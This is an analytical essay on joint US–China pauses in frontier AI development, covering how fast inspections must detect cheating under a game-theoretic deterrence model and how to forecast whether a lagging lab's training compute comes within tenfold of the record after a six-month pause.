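American labs can pause without losing ground to China if China pauses too and each country can check that the other has stopped. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted a way to slow all labs together, so that no company or country would fall behind by slowing first.

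Fist and colleagues, responding to the letter, agree that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research. They are less sure how much this automation will speed up AI or whether it will cause severe harm. They still recommend developing verification technology that would let countries make agreements without trusting each other. This is sensible given the uncertainty, because the technology takes time to develop and nobody has to use it if the danger turns out to be small.

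Amodei lists several possible kinds of international agreement, including shared testing of models and bans on clearly dangerous uses. A broad slowdown or pause is the hardest on the list, and he considers it unlikely to happen soon because verification is difficult and a country might cheat, according to 24 Chasa. He also calls a pause undesirable, citing the danger that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first, the benefits AI would bring, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

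Only the first of these reasons depends on who takes part in the pause, so thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant party. If he would, the disagreement is about whether such a pause is feasible, but if he wouldn't, better inspections can't change his mind.

The AI Futures Project would start with an American pause and try to turn it into a joint one. Lifland argues that America should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insists on racing, America should resume as slowly as it can without losing. The risk is that the talks drag on, because American labs would lose much of their capability lead in just six months. Lifland replies to Amodei that reducing the danger to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead.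 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wants a pause that lasts until alignment and security improve, which would also take more than six months.

Chinese experts quoted by Qi call the American talk of slowing down an attempt to contain China. They have a point about Amodei's plan, which combines a slowdown with stricter chip controls and action against distillation. Amodei replies that democracies need the largest possible lead to be able to slow down at all. A joint pause would be harder to describe as containment because it would also stop American labs, although it would leave China in second place for as long as it lasted. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called on all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development together, and criticised fear-mongering and confrontation.

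The United States and China have made a little diplomatic progress. Catastrophic AI risk was at the top of the agenda for the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't let either country check whether the other is secretly training a model.

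AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much more ambitious agreement, called Plan A. The US and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models while existing ones stay in use, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Most of the world's countries join by 2030. AI then improves gradually to the level of top human experts by 2035, and governments hold it there until 2040 while researchers learn to make it reliably safe. Each side declares its chips, inspectors count them and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

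Plan A deliberately lets lagging labs catch up. It makes all AI research public, spreads computing resources to other countries, and allows dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier. Lagging labs would get the leaders' methods without copying them from finished models. A forecaster who assumed that any joint pause freezes the gap between labs would badly misjudge Plan A.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation rather than a prediction, but one plausible enough to aim for. That is a fair defence of the plan, but it gives forecasters no reason to think such an agreement is likely.

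### Why inspectors have to work faster as a joint pause goes on

In Gan's analysis, if both countries stop but the follower, six months behind, secretly resumes right away, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits, it needs less time once it restarts, because chips keep accumulating and a later programme can do more research each month.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Longest average detection time that still deters cheating | Is the agreement worth its cost to both? |
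|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

If inspectors take ten months to discover a secret programme, they would find it in time at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would catch up before they found it. Inspectors also need to find the programme some time before the follower catches up, because the leader needs time to restart its own research.

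The average detection times in the table are longer than the catch-up times because deterrence doesn't require certain detection. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1 if it does. With a probability p of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5

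which means that p must be at least 32%. Inspections that take 31 months on average still have that chance of finding a secret programme within the first 12. As the follower's catch-up time gets shorter, inspectors need to work faster to have the same chance, and this costs more. After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement stays worthwhile until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it is never worth starting.

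Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so the exact months are not forecasts. A cautious government might also not accept a 32% chance of detection, because a cheating country would still succeed 68% of the time.

All this matters much less for a six-month pause. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up can't do so before the leader resumes, even if nobody detects its secret programme. Cheating could still narrow the gap, so inspections would be useful, but they wouldn't be the only thing keeping the leader ahead.

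It is different for rivals with equal compute. If such a rival copies nothing, is L months behind, and starts cheating d months into the pause, Gan's assumptions give

catch-up time in months = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × 2^(−d/12))

A rival six months behind needs 4.4 months to catch up if it cheats from the first day. It can still catch up before a six-month pause ends if it starts cheating within roughly the first two months. A rival three months behind needs only about 2.6 months. American labs are closer to a three-month gap than Chinese labs are, so a six-month agreement among American companies could need faster checks than one between America and China.

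A pause of several years needs inspections that find cheating faster over time. In Gan's example, they have to find it about twice as fast by the end of the second year as at the start. Plan A would hold AI at one level for longer than that, about five years. Cheaper inspections and faster responses would help. If the countries also carry out and verify equal safety research, the agreement in the example stays worthwhile until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

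Chinese participation also matters more in a long pause. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. A leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months, but a joint pause can continue, and 24 months of it lowers the risk to 7%. This result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk is 79%.

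A follower that cheats undetected may still lose the race. In Gan's 36-month pause scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day takes the lead after a year, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower in this case only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use its better AI against its rival before the rival retakes the lead.

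## Turning the estimate into a probability

A forecaster who knows which labs a pause stops can estimate one lab's chance of catching up. Suppose a lab's largest run is 16 times smaller than the record, a gap of 1.2 orders of magnitude. Only the leader pauses, from 1 January to 30 June 2027, and the question closes on 31 December. The lab then has about a 33% chance of being within a factor of ten of the record on the closing date, compared with 25% if nobody pauses.

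The example is invented, but its gap matches IFP's estimate of the leading American labs' compute advantage over the Chinese ones.

### One lab and one date

Both labs' runs grow at the same rate in this example, 4.6-fold a year, which is slightly less than Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold. Without a pause, the expected gap on the closing date is therefore still 1.2 orders of magnitude. A six-month pause sets the leader back 0.33 orders of magnitude, some or all of which it may regain.

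The gap has a standard error of 0.3 in log10 units, or a factor of two. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true gap is between 8 and 32 times. That much precision is possible only for labs that outsiders know fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, the standard error for the run is 0.18. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the gap between two runs known equally well has a standard error of 0.26, and allowing another 0.15 for differences in growth during the year brings it to 0.3. For two runs known only as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimate spans a ninefold range, the standard error would be 0.41 before any allowance for growth.

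The probability is then

chance of being within tenfold = Φ((1 − expected gap) ÷ standard error)

where Φ, a function found in any spreadsheet, is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors. Without a pause, the lab is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 0.67, standard errors on the wrong side of tenfold, and Φ(−0.67) is 25%.

| Case | Expected gap | Standard errors from tenfold | Chance |
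|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1.20 | −0.67 | 25% |
| Pause, leader regains nothing | 0.87 | +0.43 | 67% |
| Pause, leader regains half | 1.035 | −0.12 | 45% |
| Pause, leader regains everything | 1.20 | −0.67 | 25% |

With fivefold growth, the two middle figures in the last column would be 69% and 47%.

The forecaster now has to decide how likely each degree of recovery is. Reasonable weights are 10% for none, 20% for half and 70% for full recovery:

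0.10 × 67% + 0.20 × 45% + 0.70 × 25% ≈ 33%

These weights imply an average recovery of 80%, the bottom of the range suggested earlier for lost compute. The bottom is appropriate because that range applies once the leader has finished its first big run after the pause, and it may not have done so by 31 December. A run as long as GPT-6 Astra's, started on 1 July, would finish by the end of October, so the leader would have regained nothing only if the run slipped by more than two months, which is possible but unlikely. Half recovery covers a leader that finishes a smaller run than it otherwise would have, perhaps because whatever caused the pause has made it cautious.

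Giving the three cases equal weight would raise the probability to 46%, but this would mean that the leader regains only half of the lost compute on average, which is hard to reconcile with the number of chips it would have waiting. If the question closed on 30 June, the leader could not yet have regained any compute, and the probability would be 67%.

### Several labs

Suppose three labs are each 16 times behind. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one came within tenfold would be 58% without a pause (1 − 0.75³) and 70% with one (1 − 0.67³).

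The three labs' chances aren't independent, because each gap is measured from the same record. If the record is twice as large as people think, all three labs are further behind. If the leader recovers well, all three lose ground. Suppose half of the variance in each gap comes from uncertainty about the record, which gives the errors a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one lab comes within tenfold of the record is then 47% without a pause and 56% with one.

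The same mistake, however, understates the chance that all three labs catch up. Without a pause, multiplying the labs' separate probabilities gives less than 2%, but accounting for the correlation gives about 7%.

Labs also share suppliers and governments. A tighter export rule would hold back every Chinese lab at once and widen all their gaps. A general chip shortage could slow the leader too and leave the gaps as they were. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so for now they can grow faster than chip production. Within a few years, their growth may depend much more on total production.

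One way to avoid multiplying is to directly forecast the number of models near the record. Epoch AI uses this number as a separate input, with a conservative and an aggressive version, when it projects how many models will exceed a given size.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The last column is the difference between the chance with a pause and the chance without one, which is 8 percentage points in the main example.

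| Input | Range | Chance with a pause | Added by the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging lab's growth over the year | Twofold to eightfold | 6% to 63% | 3 to 7 points |
| Leader's recovery | None to full | 67% to 25% | 42 to 0 points |
| Distance behind at the start | 13 to 32 times | 45% to 9% | 8 to 4 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.2 to 0.4 | 27% to 37% | 11 to 6 points |
| Both labs' yearly growth | 3.3-fold to sixfold | 32% to 35% | 6 to 10 points |

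The probability depends most on how much the lagging lab scales up. Alibaba scaled up about twofold in a year, and xAI scaled up more than eightfold for Grok 3. A forecaster with one day for research would therefore do best to find out how many chips the lagging lab has and whether it has a big run in progress.

The leader's recovery matters much more for estimating the effect of the pause itself. In the main example, that effect ranges from 0 to 42 points depending on recovery, while no other input changes it by more than 5 points.

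The growth rate that both labs share hardly matters, although it is the number people most often look up. The low end of its range comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

### A date three years away

If the question closes on 31 December 2029 instead, the expected gap without a pause is still 1.2, but the standard error rises to 0.52, because an error of 0.15 orders in one year's relative growth becomes 0.45 if it persists for three years. The chance without a pause rises to 35%, only because the greater uncertainty moves it closer to 50%.

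The leader would have had two and a half years to recover, so full recovery deserves more weight, perhaps 85%, with 10% for half recovery and 5% for none. The chance with a pause is then 37%, about two points higher than without one. Almost any other change in those three years would have a larger effect.

For instance, Epoch AI estimates that longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Suppose that contribution ends for the leader at the end of 2027, while the lagging lab can still lengthen its runs. The leader would lose a third of its growth over the next two years, or about 0.44 orders of magnitude, and the lagging lab's chance of catching up would rise to 68% even if nobody paused. The leader could prevent this by buying more chips.

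Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for current trends to continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for why they might not are changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research. Any of these could affect the leader and the lagging lab differently, so even a standard error of 0.52 may be too small.

### Worlds with a pause and the effect of a pause

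The calculation above estimates the causal effect of a pause, because it compares the same lab with and without one. Forecasting platforms usually ask for a conditional probability instead, the probability that the lab will catch up if a pause happens. The two can lead to very different answers because pauses don't happen at random.

A leader is more willing to pause when it is far ahead. Suppose a lagging lab is equally likely to be 13 or 32 times behind, and the leader has a 5% chance of pausing in the first case and a 20% chance in the second.

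| | 13 times behind | 32 times behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of catching up without a pause | 37% | 5% |
| Chance of catching up with a pause | 45% | 9% |

The pause raises the lab's chance of catching up in both columns, by 8 points and 4 points. But four-fifths of the pauses happen when the lab is 32 times behind, so its overall chance is only 16% with a pause, compared with 22% without one. Someone who subtracted one conditional forecast from the other would wrongly conclude that pausing makes catch-up less likely.

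Incidents cause a similar problem, because an accident that makes the leader stop can also slow its rivals. Rivals would then make slower progress in the worlds with a pause, even if the pause did nothing to slow them.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a partial solution in which forecasters add the likely causes to the condition. For this question, a forecaster would compare worlds with and without a pause that have the same gap on 1 January and the same recent incidents. Ten such yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for an AI forecaster. At least one company already tries something like this. Nobody has studied how well it works, though the Forecasting Research Institute has begun testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and replay it.

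A conditional forecast can't be tested if its condition is never met. Fifteen people on the forecasting platform Metaculus estimated that artificial general intelligence would arrive in May 2030 if at least three leading labs agreed before 2026 to constrain their models' capabilities, and in April 2028 if they didn't. The labs made no such agreement, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. The two-year difference can't show how much an agreement would have delayed AI, partly because labs may be more likely to agree if they already expect slow progress.

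In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, whether, before 2029, two years would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. This measure counts better methods as extra compute, equal to the additional compute the old methods would have needed to produce an equally good model.

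The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. So the groups disagreed largely about whether AI would get that good. Forecasters who disagree about a pause could do the same, for instance by assuming that the leader finishes a record run within four months of restarting. If their answers then converge, they disagree mainly about how quickly the leader would recover.

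Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply and that improvements made after pretraining were more likely to speed up, which is another reason to forecast compute and capability separately. But the sample was tiny, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The forecasts were also conditional on a test result, which may be a sign of faster progress as much as a cause of it.

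### What existing forecasts can supply

None of the public forecasts asks whether a six-month pause would bring a lagging lab within tenfold. Several cover one part of the question.

The best-known forecasts concern whether labs would pause at all. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), 85 forecasters gave a 2.5% chance of a safety pause on all training runs above some size before 2026. By November 2025, 133 forecasters put the chance at 0.1%, according to Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing* (2023), whose own question stood at 0.5%. A pause of any length by any one of the three labs would have counted, under the rules quoted in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. An earlier question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), about pausing a model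 over dangerous capabilities by the end of 2024, resolved "No" for all three labs.

The pause question closed on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI announced its first pause that August. So 0.1% was a sensible forecast for the few weeks that remained, but a poor guide to the following year. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows a market that runs to the end of 2026, includes xAI and defines a pause much more loosely. Its price in June implied a 13% chance, two months before OpenAI did what the wording seems to describe. These forecasts can help estimate the probability of a pause but not the chance that lagging labs catch up, and most of the pauses they would count are far too short to matter here.

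Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) also covers the compute gap between countries, but it measures the gap as a difference, not a ratio. Its 23 forecasters gave a median difference of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP between the largest models of non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. A later figure, with 24 forecasters, was 2.6 × 10²⁵. A difference of that size could mean runs of 2.8 × 10²⁵ and 0.2 × 10²⁵, which are 14 times apart, or runs of 100 × 10²⁵ and 97.4 × 10²⁵, which are practically equal.

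The forecast also looks out of date. In 2025, Grok 4's training run used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP more than the largest known Chinese run, and that gap is roughly 18 times the later median. These forecasters may expect China to almost catch up by 2030, but it seems more likely that they haven't thought about the question since the record was much smaller.

A question about time is easier to use. In Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), the median forecast among 14 forecasters was that a Chinese lab would do the same 11.6 months later. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year, that lag equals a compute gap of only about 4.4 times. Forecasting closed in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Western labs had passed 1e26 FLOP by February 2025, so the median forecast implied that a Chinese lab would reach it in early 2026. This lag applies only to reaching 1e26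 FLOP, and the gap to the largest training run so far may be much wider.

The research organisation RAND has a question closer to this one on its forecasting site. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether an American lab, and separately a non-American lab, will publish a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. The question is still open, and the consensus in mid-December 2025 was 81% for an American lab and 55% for a non-American one (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*).

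The second figure seems high, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be 28 times as large as the largest Chinese run known in 2025, and Chinese labs' runs grew slowly that year. The first could depend on a small correction to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which is just under 10²⁷ FLOP. The two percentages don't measure the gap between labs, since both labs could pass 10²⁷ FLOP while one was still 20 times ahead of the other. RAND's rules for settling the question are worth copying. Developers' own statements come first, then Epoch AI's estimates, then experts. One weakness is that a speculative estimate counts as much as a confident one.

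The rules matter because even a sensible forecast can be worthless if no one can judge the outcome. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) gave a 90% chance of an official finding that a model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, and within weeks Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 had passed that threshold by Epoch AI's estimates.

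The nearest match to the tenfold definition comes from a 2023 workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. Participants forecast whether, in 2030, more than ten actors would have completed a training run within one order of magnitude of the one that produced transformative AI. The median forecast was 51% or 68%, depending on American policy on AI hardware. The difference is a direct estimate of how much a policy changes the number of labs in range, but only five or six people answered the average question.

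### How accurate such forecasts are

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, made forecasts for the end of 2025. They predicted several benchmark results well. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%.

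The forecasters did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. That is an error of 0.28 orders of magnitude in one year, almost as large as the standard error in the worked example. The survey didn't ask about training compute, but labs pay for chips partly out of revenue, so a forecaster could easily be as wrong about the compute used in a lab's next run.

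*The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that leading forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. This record is a reason to use a wider standard error, but it doesn't in itself make catch-up more likely, because faster progress at the leading lab widens the gap.

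### Common errors and reasons to update

Forecasters can get the calculation right and still make one of these mistakes:

- Answering "no" because the central estimate is more than tenfold. In the example, that estimate leaves a 25% chance of "yes" even without a pause.
- Forecasting the true gap when a database's estimate will settle the question. If the database is slow to revise its figures, its next number may be easier to predict than the truth.
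- Counting recovery twice, once in the weights and again by assuming that the leader grows unusually fast after restarting.
- Forgetting that the pause may not happen. If it has a 10% chance, the lab's overall chance of catching up is 0.1 × 33% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 26%.
- Using the compute result for capability, where the leader probably recovers less and the lagging lab can copy.

New information should change the 33% by very different amounts. These figures assume that everything else stays the same:

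| Observation | New chance |
|---|---|
| The leader has not started a big run by early October, so it cannot finish one of Astra's length by 31 December | 67% |
| The leader finishes a run as large as it would have done without the pause | 25% |
| Another lab takes over the record and keeps up the leader's old pace | 25% |
| The lagging lab finishes a run twice as large as expected | 70% |
| New evidence halves the estimate of the lagging lab's runs | 9% |

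Revisions as large as the last one can happen, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, is a useful source on the leader. It estimates how much compute five top developers use for research, training and serving customers. If a paused lab moves chips to serving customers and keeps them there after June, half recovery deserves more weight.
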